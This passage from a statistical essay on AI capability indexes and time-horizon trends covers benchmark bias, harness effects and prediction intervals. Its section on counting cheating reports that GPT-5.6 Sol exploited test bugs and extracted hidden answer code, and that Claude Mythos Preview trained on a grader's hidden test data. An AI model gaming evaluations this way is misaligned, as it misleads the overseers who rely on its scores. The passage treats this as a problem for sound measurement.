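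More data of the same kind can make a biased estimate more misleading. Suppose a capability score has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 1 point. A 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value 83% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged, so the interval would contain the true value only 48% of the time. With sixteen times as much data, it would do so only 2% of the time.

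### One number for uneven skills

A capability score treats a model as equally strong in every field, apart from random scatter. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored above prediction on SWE-bench Verified and below it on GeoBench, which suggests that this assumption is only roughly true. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns across many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

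The main component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability. The next component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests of multi-step computer work and negative for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

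Of the two models that set the ECI's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five highest on this smaller component and GPT-5 is among the five lowest. Adding more tests of computer work to the index would therefore tend to bring their scores closer together, and the rescaling would stretch the gap back to 20 points. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by one point and GPT-5 fell by one before rescaling, a model at 160 would move to 162.2 with no change in its own raw capability.

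The mix of benchmarks also directly affects a model's estimated capability. Suppose a model performs like a typical model rated 158 on software and like a typical model rated 150 on mathematics. Twelve equally informative benchmarks each give an estimate of its rating, with an independent error of 2 points.

| Benchmarks in the index | Capability score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 software, 4 mathematics | 155.3 | 154.4–156.3 |
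| 6 software, 6 mathematics | 154.0 | 153.1–154.9 |
| 4 software, 8 mathematics | 152.7 | 151.7–153.6 |

The top and bottom intervals don't overlap, although the model is the same. Redrawing the benchmarks in the top row would widen its interval to about 2 points either way, because some redraws would contain more mathematics than others. It would still be centred on 155.3 and exclude 152.7.

Each of these scores correctly describes the model's average ability on one mix of tasks. The error comes from applying the score to a different mix. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the extreme case of a highly specialized model, which can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

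A model family's relative strengths and weaknesses can also change, so past gaps are unreliable for correcting a new model's score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general ECI implied. They did worse on mathematics, but that gap had shrunk to within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

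The gaps can be far larger outside the fields a test covers. When METR applied its time-horizon method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At one doubling every six and a half months, that gap is about three to three and a half years of progress.

### Which scores exist

Most possible scores in a fit like the ECI are missing, and why they are missing can matter more than how many are missing. If an evaluator skips a benchmark because money runs out, the missing score is as likely to be above the fit's prediction as below it, so the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. Much the same is true when evaluators don't run a strong model on an old, easy benchmark, because the fit already accounts for the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The estimate becomes biased when a score is more likely to be missing because the model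 did worse on that benchmark than its general capability would suggest.

Suppose a developer tests its model on ten equally informative benchmarks, each of which estimates the model's capability with an independent error of 5 points.

| Results the developer publishes | Average bias | Standard error an analyst would calculate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0 | 1.6 |
| Five chosen at random | 0 | 2.2 |
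| The five most favourable | +3.7 | 1.4 |

If a developer publishes only its most favourable results, the estimate rises by 3.7 points. Those results also vary less than the full set, so an analyst who estimates the noise from their scatter will report a narrower interval.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may publish only flattering scores. To limit the effect, it runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whatever the outcome. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 given earlier. Only 14 of the 59 rely on scores reported by developers. Most of those 14 are older question-answering tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting probably affects early models more than recent ones.

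Anthropic's version of the index depends more on the developer's choices because most of its benchmarks are internal. Anthropic considers benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. It used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this set has its own selection effect. A company is likely to track the skills it is trying to improve.

Only a few shared benchmarks and models link Anthropic's internal results to those of other companies' models. If the two groups of results used different test settings, the difference could shift the capability estimates for all of Anthropic's models relative to the rest. Refitting on a random four-fifths of the benchmarks would not correct this.

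Benchmark creators also select which questions to include. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. If a creator keeps questions because current models fail them, some of those failures will be bad luck that a new model is unlikely to share. In the extreme case, a model scores zero on a test made up only of questions it failed. An equally capable model that fails different questions will score higher and appear more capable.

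### The software around the model

To take a test, a model needs software called a harness or scaffold, which passes it each task, gives it tools and controls what it can remember from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and its scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

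ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's private reasoning between steps and compact long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

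| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort made a difference of 45 points on one harness and about 3 on the other, so the benefit of more reasoning depended on how the harness handled memory.

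OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

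ARC-AGI-3 is not one of the ECI's benchmarks, but if it were, and had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, those two scores would give ECI estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that are 6.7 points apart. The error formula, with σ_b at 0.05, would give each estimate a standard error of only 1.0 to 1.4 points. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of sixteen equally informative benchmarks, replacing one score with the other would change the model's average by about 0.4 points. But if unsuitable software lowered the estimate from all sixteen benchmarks by the same amount, the average would be 6.7 points too low.

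If a harness held every model back equally, the low scores would mostly raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty. But a harness can affect some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of models trained another way.

Astra's two best scores are both valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. It plans to publish both results. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how widely people compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the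 Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

Analysts often can't separate such effects. Epoch AI suspects that test settings explain why its scores sometimes differ from other evaluators' scores, but evaluators often don't report the prompt or the amount of randomness they used.

### How to count cheating

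The choice of scoring rule can change an estimate even when the attempts being scored stay the same. METR (2026) found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its January task suite. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

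| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

At the lowest estimated horizon, 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A horizon of 270 hours would be 4.6 doublings higher, or two and a half years further along the long-run trend.

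In a simplified example, a model attempts thirty unrelated 12-hour tasks once each. It solves ten honestly, fails ten honestly and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 67% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, these rates alone would imply horizons of 3.8, 12 and 38 hours. The bootstrap would redraw the tasks but apply the same rule for scoring cheating in every refit.

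Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have honestly solved any of the tasks it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. If METR caught all the cheating, the horizon the model would have had without cheating lies between the two resulting estimates, before allowing for luck in the sample of tasks. Discarding the attempts gives an estimate in between, but it has the same problem as selectively missing scores. If a model cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, discarding those attempts removes mostly would-be failures and makes the model look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information about a strong model.

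Evaluators don't all score cheating the same way. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated in two of Anthropic's research tests, for example by training a forecasting system on the grader's hidden test data, Anthropic excluded the affected attempts from the final scores, whereas METR would normally have counted them as failures.

Each published interval for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes one rule. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate implies a standard error of about 0.8 doublings. If an analyst gave all three rules equal weight, the differences between the resulting estimates would add a standard deviation of at least 1.9 doublings. Equal weights are hard to justify, and the calculation still leaves out uncertainty from the harness. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats.

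METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but the judgement isn't an independent test of the trend because it was partly based on it.

### What one index still predicts

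Despite these problems, a single number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an R² of 0.81 means predictions are typically off by about 11 points. Estimating several skills for each model would require more scores than many models have.

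Different benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, where 1 means identical rankings. The ECI's correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of that correlation arises because the index uses those benchmarks.

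Much of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. For two benchmarks that measure general capability with equal and independent errors, the correlation is

correlation = (spread in capability)² / ((spread in capability)² + (benchmark-specific spread)²)

Suppose models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each benchmark adds its own deviations with a standard deviation of 9 points. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 0.74. Among recent models whose capabilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation between the same benchmarks would be 0.24. An index can therefore distinguish generations of models very well but poorly predict which of two current models will do better on a particular kind of work.

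How well the index predicts results on unfamiliar tasks depends on why the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI suggests that one underlying ability may drive performance on all of them, or that developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. If developers are improving the abilities separately, a high score would be weak evidence about a skill that nobody has trained. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for this second explanation. A benchmark of an unusual skill would be a better test, but outside researchers can't see what a model was trained on, so they don't know which skills are unusual for it.

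## Predicting one model from the trend line

A newly announced model often has no independent test results, and a planned model has none. Analysts can still estimate the model's capability from a trend fitted to other models, using its release date, training compute or value on another index. A prediction interval for this estimate covers both the error in the fitted line and the new model's own distance from the line.

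### The line and the newcomer

For a straight line fitted to the capability scores of n models, the standard error of the line at date t₀ is

s × √(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The tᵢ are the release dates, t̄ is their average, and s is the residual standard deviation, or how far a model typically falls from the line. The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as t₀ moves away from t̄ because an error in the slope shifts the line more at dates farther from the average.

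For one new model released at t₀, the standard error is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The extra 1 is the new model's own scatter. A prediction misses by the error of the line plus the model's deviation from the true trend. The new model had no part in the fit, so the two are independent and their variances add. (Since s comes from estimated scores, it includes their measurement error as well as real differences between models.)

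In a hypothetical example, 12 models are released at even intervals over two years, capability grows by 15 points a year, and the residual standard deviation s is 1.5 points. Half a year after the last release, the standard error is 1.12 points for the line and 1.87 for a new model. Estimating s from only 12 models adds uncertainty, so a 95% range extends 2.23 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The range is therefore plus or minus 2.5 points for the line and 4.2 for a new model, or 2.0 and 3.3 months of progress.

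Adding models to the same two years narrows the first range much more than the second.

| Models in the fit | 95% range for the line | 95% range for one new model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±4.1 | ±5.8 |
| 12 | ±2.5 | ±4.2 |
| 48 | ±1.2 | ±3.2 |
| 192 | ±0.6 | ±3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.9 |

With 192 models, an analyst would know the trend to within half a month of progress but could predict the next model's position only to within about two and a half months either way. Reducing the remaining 2.9 points of uncertainty would require a better predictor, one that explains why some models score above the trend line and others below it.

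### Intervals tested on withheld models

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* applies the same logic to real benchmark scores. Its model is fitted to 285 openly available language models from 170 families, each a set of models built the same way in different sizes. A language model's level on each of four skills is its family's level plus a contribution from its size and amount of training data. An S-shaped curve converts these skill levels into an expected score on each of 12 benchmarks.

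To predict an untested model's score on a benchmark, the program first randomly draws values for the fit's parameters from their estimated error distribution. It then draws a level for the model's family that is consistent with the results of the family's other models, and finally a score from the beta distribution around the resulting expected score. It repeats these three draws many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the prediction interval. The first two draws correspond to the error of the line, and the third to the extra 1 in the formula.

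The researchers withheld about ten models, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, but kept smaller siblings of each in the data. They report that "nearly all" the intervals contained the observed scores. They give no count, so readers can't tell whether the intervals were the right width or somewhat too wide. The result is also little evidence of how well the method would predict a model from a new family, which would have no siblings in the data.

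To find out why the intervals were wide, they fixed the parameters and the family levels at their average values and repeated only the third draw, and the intervals stayed almost as wide. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the scatter of individual scores around the fit, which includes real differences between models that size, data and family don't capture. Adding more models to the fit would do little to reduce this scatter. The intervals were widest for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores don't rise cleanly with model size. Letting the amount of scatter depend on size and data narrowed some intervals and widened others.

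### What a high R² hides

Analysts often defend a prediction by citing the R² of the fit behind it. Ho and colleagues did so when they converted their capability scores into METR's time horizons with the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability on their original scale. They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that had both values and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The median for converting a single benchmark in the same way was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had taken it and also had a METR horizon, and the researchers warn that high correlations come easily with so few.

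An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. The typical error depends on the square root of that share:

residual standard deviation = standard deviation of log horizons × √(1 − R²)

If the natural logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 2, the residual standard deviation is 0.77. A 95% range then extends 1.52 each way on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 4.6. A model with a predicted horizon of two hours could actually have a horizon anywhere from 26 minutes to nine hours. An R² of 0.95 would reduce the factor to 2.4, and an R² of 0.99 would reduce it to 1.5.

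R² falls when the models are more alike, as does the correlation between two benchmarks. If the scatter were the same but the models' log horizons had a standard deviation of 1, R² would be only 0.4, though the formula would be just as accurate for each model.

Ho and colleagues also used the conversion to make what they call a naive forecast. Their frontier trend rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended three years to October 2028, it gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone would produce a ratio of e^(3.69 × 0.66), or 11.4, because a difference of 0.22 units a year adds up to 0.66 units in three years. The interval therefore seems to include uncertainty about the trend but not the scatter around the conversion. If that scatter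 were included, with the same assumed standard deviation of 2, the top of the range for one model would be nearly 50 times the bottom.

### A forecast made before the measurement

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon on 7 April 2026, about a month before METR published one. Donahue had METR horizons for 19 models and calculated their capability scores from developer-reported benchmark results, using a method like that of Ho and colleagues. Mythos scored 186.6, almost 10 points above Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the 19. A straight line fitted to the 14 most recent models gave Mythos a predicted horizon of about 16 hours.

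METR's estimate in May was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The agreement is encouraging but proves little, because the estimate is so close to the limit of METR's suite. Donahue also fitted six curves to all 19 models. The resulting predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, and five of the six lie inside METR's interval.

His chart shows a 90% band, made by refitting the line to resampled sets of models, that covers only the error of the line. In his published data, a straight line through the 13 models with scores of 130 or more has an R² of 0.97 and predicts 16.8 hours for Mythos. The formulas above give a 95% range of 13.1 to 21.5 hours for the line and 10.6 to 26.6 hours for a single model. Both ranges assume that the line stays straight beyond the last data point.

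Two models in the data show how large the scatter can be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, so a trend line based on release date would predict the same horizon for both. METR estimated 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their capability scores, 177.0 and 173.8, explain only part of the gap, since the line based on those scores predicts 9.1 and 7.4 hours.

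Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have optimized Opus 4.6 for long autonomous tasks. If so, the next Anthropic model might share the advantage. Opus 4.6 did about a third better than the trend line, and applying the same ratio to Mythos would raise the prediction from 16.8 to about 22 hours. One model is weak evidence for this adjustment, but leaving the prediction at 16.8 hours also assumes that Opus 4.6's advantage would not carry over.

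Donahue found that capability scores computed from developers' own results differ from those computed from independent tests by about 6 to 11 points. On his line the horizon doubles about every 11 points, so using a score from the wrong source would change the prediction by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He therefore used developers' results for every model but one.

Other predictions have also been too low. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a line to the time horizons of leading models released before February 2025 and compares it with the eight leading models measured afterwards. All eight were above the line, and their median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one, a gap equal to a year of progress at the long-run rate. This comparison was made in hindsight. Still, if the line had been right and the models had scattered around it independently, the chance of all eight landing above it would have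 been about 1 in 256. An error common to all eight predictions, such as a change in the trend, is a more likely explanation, and the prediction interval doesn't account for that kind of error.

### From compute to capability

Training compute might seem a better predictor than a date, because it describes something about the model itself. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, studied 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, on 37,682 questions. They found that a model's ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

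ability = a × log(compute) + b

Each model has its own slope a and intercept b. A few early checkpoints can therefore help predict how that model will perform after more training, but they don't give the slope and intercept of a model built differently.

In *A Latent Variable Framework*, predictions of benchmark scores from compute alone missed by 14.2 percentage points on average. Giving each model family its own intercept cut the average error to 4.8 points. The error fell most on MuSR, from 25.6 to 4.3 points, and did not fall on a set of hard mathematics problems. However, the researchers say they excluded the test models' families from the fit, which would have left no results from which to estimate those families' intercepts. This makes the size of the improvement less certain.

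Two models trained with equal compute can also have different strengths because their developers divided it differently between model size and training data. For language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), so a large model trained on little text can use as much compute as a small one trained on a great deal. In the latent-variable study, mathematical skill depended more on training data (coefficient 0.77) than on model size (0.43), while common-sense reasoning depended more on size (0.84) than on data (0.38).

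An error in the slope becomes important when the new model used far more compute than the models in the fit. Suppose capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues is

C = k × ln(compute) + b

and k is 0.12 for one family and 0.20 for another. These values are only for illustration. Ten times the compute would then add 0.28 units in the first family and 0.46 in the second. The difference is worth four months of progress at 0.55 units a year, and the conversion formula turns it into a factor of two in time horizon. By comparison, misjudging the compute itself by a factor of two would cost two to three months.

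The slope has an even larger effect on estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvement in what developers get from the same amount of compute. If capability grows by g units a year while compute grows by a factor r, the yearly gain in efficiency is

e^(g/k) / r

With g at 0.55 and r at 4, a slope k of 0.20 implies that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year, and a slope of 0.12 implies about 24-fold. Because k is in the exponent, a moderate difference in slope produces a sixfold difference in the estimated rate. Anyone who predicts a future model's capability from its compute and an assumed rate of algorithmic progress should take the slope and that rate from the same fit, so that errors in the slope partly cancel.

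### Related models and record-holders

The formulas for the line and the new model treat every release as independent evidence, but models built on the same base tend to fall on the same side of the trend. Suppose the 12 models in the invented example came out in four batches of three, and the residuals of any two models in a batch had a correlation of 0.5. The 12 models would then provide as much information about the line as six unrelated ones, and the line's standard error would be 1.4 times what the formula gives for those release dates.

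The same correlation improves the prediction when other models from the new model's family have been tested. Suppose family averages vary around the trend line with a standard deviation of 3 points, and models vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table does not include the error in the trend line itself.

| Tested siblings | 95% range for the new model |
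|---|---|
| None | ±6.6 |
| 1 | ±3.9 |
| 4 | ±3.3 |
| Unlimited | ±2.9 |

The first tested model from the same family improves a forecast far more than all the later ones do. A forecast for the successor to a well-tested model can therefore be much more precise than one for a new company's first model, even if both have the same release date. The benefit disappears if the developer changes its methods so much that the old family's deviation from the trend line no longer applies.

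Many published trends use only frontier models, those that were the best available when released. There are few of them, which widens both ranges. They are also a selected group, because a model counts as frontier only if it scores higher than its rivals. Suppose five companies release models at about the same time, and the scores scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the five will be, on average, 1.7 points above that common average, and the best scores from successive rounds will have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. A 95% range built from those best scores would contain the score of a randomly chosen new model only about 55% of the time.

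A frontier trend therefore estimates the capability of the best model available at a given date. Using it to predict a particular model's capability assumes that the model will set a record, which nobody knows until someone has tested it. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four months of progress. A release date alone is not enough to predict which of several such closely matched models will be strongest.

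### Several curves through the same points

The calculations so far assume that the trend is a straight line, but a bend could easily go undetected in the invented example. If growth had risen steadily from 12.5 points a year at the start to 17.5 at the end, the curvature would equal one standard error of its estimate, which would give an analyst no good reason to reject a straight line. The table compares the effect of that bend on a prediction with the two ranges from the formulas.

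| Time after the last model | 95% range for the line | 95% range for one new model | Shift from the hidden bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | ±2.5 | ±4.2 | 2.3 |
| One year | ±3.2 | ±4.6 | 4.5 |
| Two years | ±4.7 | ±5.8 | 10.7 |

For a prediction six months ahead, scatter between models matters more than the bend in the trend line. Two years ahead, the bend would put a typical model well outside its prediction interval.

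*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's task results to model how ability grows with release date: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. On this scale, a straight line means that horizons double at a constant rate. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely, as the table of expected dates and 95% credible intervals shows.

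| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

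The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months. A model released in November 2027 would therefore have a predicted horizon of one month on the quadratic curve and about a fifth of that on the straight line. Each curve's interval assumes that the curve is correct. If an analyst weighted the first three curves equally, the disagreement between them would add nearly as much variance to the one-month date as the average uncertainty within each curve. For the 125-year date, the disagreement would add about 1.6 times as much variance as the uncertainty within each curve.

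A commenter on the analysis who was involved in METR's work pointed out that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period. The author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve fitted a visible kink in the combined data well. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the results contained almost no information about it.

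The choice of starting year can have a similar effect. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits one straight line to METR's leading models since 2023 and another to those since 2019. The first reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2027, with a 90% bootstrap range of April 2027 to February 2028 that doesn't account for the choice of starting year. The second reaches it in November 2028, nine months after that range ends.

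## Comparing models and judging whether one departs from the trend

People compare a new model's score with a rival's or with the score expected from a trend. Either way, the gap is between two uncertain numbers. The error in that gap depends on whether the two numbers tend to be wrong in the same direction, which separate error bars can't show.

### The error of a difference

For two models A and B, the variance (the squared standard error) of the difference between their scores is

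variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance describes how far the two errors move together. It is zero if they are unrelated, and positive if the luck that raises A's score tends to raise B's as well. When both scores have a standard error of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

error of the difference = e × √(2(1 − ρ))

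When two models attempt the same tasks, the errors in their capability estimates are usually positively correlated. For example, if each model attempts the same 100 unrelated tasks once, an unusually easy sample of tasks will raise both estimates.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

Model A passes 60% of 100 tasks and model B passes 50% of the same tasks. If the models had taken separate samples of 100 tasks, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from −3.7 to 23.7. Because they took the same tasks, their results are correlated, which reduces the standard error to 4.4 points and narrows the interval to 1.5 to 18.5. The 80 tasks on which both models passed or both failed don't help show which is better. Of the other 20, A passed 15 and B passed 5. Two equally good models would produce a split at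 least that uneven about 4% of the time.

The table shows how large a lead has to be before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The scores have standard errors of 2 points, and the time horizons have error bars of a factor of two in each direction.

| Correlation between errors | Lead needed in score | Ratio needed in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 points | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 points | 2.0 |
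| 0.8 | 2.5 points | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 1.4 |

Kwa wrote for METR that correlated performance makes the error bars for comparisons between models "a bit smaller". But he thought it made little sense to care whether a model's horizon was 10% or 20% above the previous best. With the error bars in the table, a 20% lead would be distinguishable from zero only if the correlation were above 0.96.

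Errors that affect two models equally cancel when the models are compared. If the fit puts a benchmark's difficulty 3 points too high, the estimates that both models get from that benchmark rise by 3 points and the gap between them doesn't change. An unsuitable harness or an unusual strength in one field may affect only one of the models, and that error doesn't cancel. Models with few benchmarks in common also share few errors. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it had scores for the model from only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 at previous launches. Anthropic therefore recalculated the estimates for Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview using the same 11, which gave 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

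An analyst with access to the fit can find the error of the difference between two models' scores directly, by subtracting model B's score from model A's in every refit or Bayesian draw. The share of Bayesian draws in which A is ahead is the probability that A is better, given the fit's assumptions. Outsiders usually can't do this. Anthropic presented the first scores from its index only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, from the statistics newsletter abstatisticalconsulting, uses values extracted from the image.

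### Overlapping intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap as a sign that the models are equal. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the intervals extend 3.9 points each way and overlap until the gap reaches 7.8. A gap of about 5.5 points is already significant at the 5% level if the errors are uncorrelated, and about 2.5 is enough if their correlation is 0.8.

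The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models differ because each one's estimate falls outside the other's interval. A gap of 4.5 points meets that condition, but if the errors are unrelated, it is too small to separate the models at the 95% level. Failing to separate two models also isn't evidence that they are equal. If A leads B by 1 point and the errors are unrelated, A could be anywhere from 4.5 points worse to 6.5 points better.

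### The luck of the top scorer

Ranking models creates a further error. Suppose five models are equally capable and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, because the model that ranks first is usually one whose error raised its score. It will lead the runner-up by 1.3 points on average.

| Equally capable models compared | Average excess in the top score |
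|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |

Shared errors don't contribute to this excess because they raise or lower every score together. If the errors of the five models had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would fall to 1.0 point. Real differences in capability also reduce it, since the top-scoring model may rank first partly because it is more capable. If true capabilities varied with a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors were independent, the top score would be about 1.6 points too high. Retesting the top-scoring model on new tasks would remove the excess on average.

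The same selection affects the data behind a trend. Anthropic fits its trend line using only each model's highest-scoring configuration and drops any model that doesn't advance the frontier. Both rules tend to select scores that are high partly by luck. If every model had the same number of configurations, this would raise all the scores by a similar amount and hardly change the slope. If newer models have more reasoning-effort settings than older ones, their scores are raised more and the line becomes too steep. People also tend to ask whether a model has broken the trend only after it scores surprisingly high.

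### Weighing the trend against the measurement

When a score is noisy, the trend can help estimate the model's true capability. Suppose the trend predicts a value of 158 for a new model with a standard deviation of 2, which includes the scatter of individual models around the line. The model then scores 163 with a standard error of 3. Weighting each value by its precision, as for scores from separate benchmarks, gives

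(158/2² + 163/3²) / (1/2² + 1/3²) = 159.5

with a standard deviation of 1.7. The trend gets 69% of the weight because it is the more precise of the two. The 5-point gap is not very surprising either. The difference between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of 3.6, so a gap of 5 points or more, in one direction or the other, would occur about 17% of the time even if nothing about the trend had changed.

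A reasonable objection is that this procedure hides real breaks from the trend. If progress has sped up and the new model really is 5 points above the old line, the weighted estimate is only 1.5 points above it. The problem gets worse if analysts use weighted estimates in the next trend fit, because those estimates have already been pulled toward the old line and bias the new fit toward it.

The simplest answer is to report both values. The measured 163 is the right number for fitting trends and looking for breaks, and the weighted 159.5 is the better guess at this model's capability if the trend still holds. The weighting can also allow for breaks. For example, an analyst could give each new model a 10% chance of belonging to a break, in which case its capability would have a standard deviation of 8 points around the trend line instead of 2.

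| Measured score | Estimate if no break is possible | Estimate allowing for a break | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 159.5 | 159.8 | 9% |
| 166 | 160.5 | 161.7 | 26% |
| 170 | 161.7 | 167.3 | 82% |

A score of 163 barely changes the probability of a break, while a score of 170 is strong enough evidence to largely outweigh the trend. The result depends on the initial 10% probability, and analysts who start with different probabilities will disagree about scores in the middle of the range.

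### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

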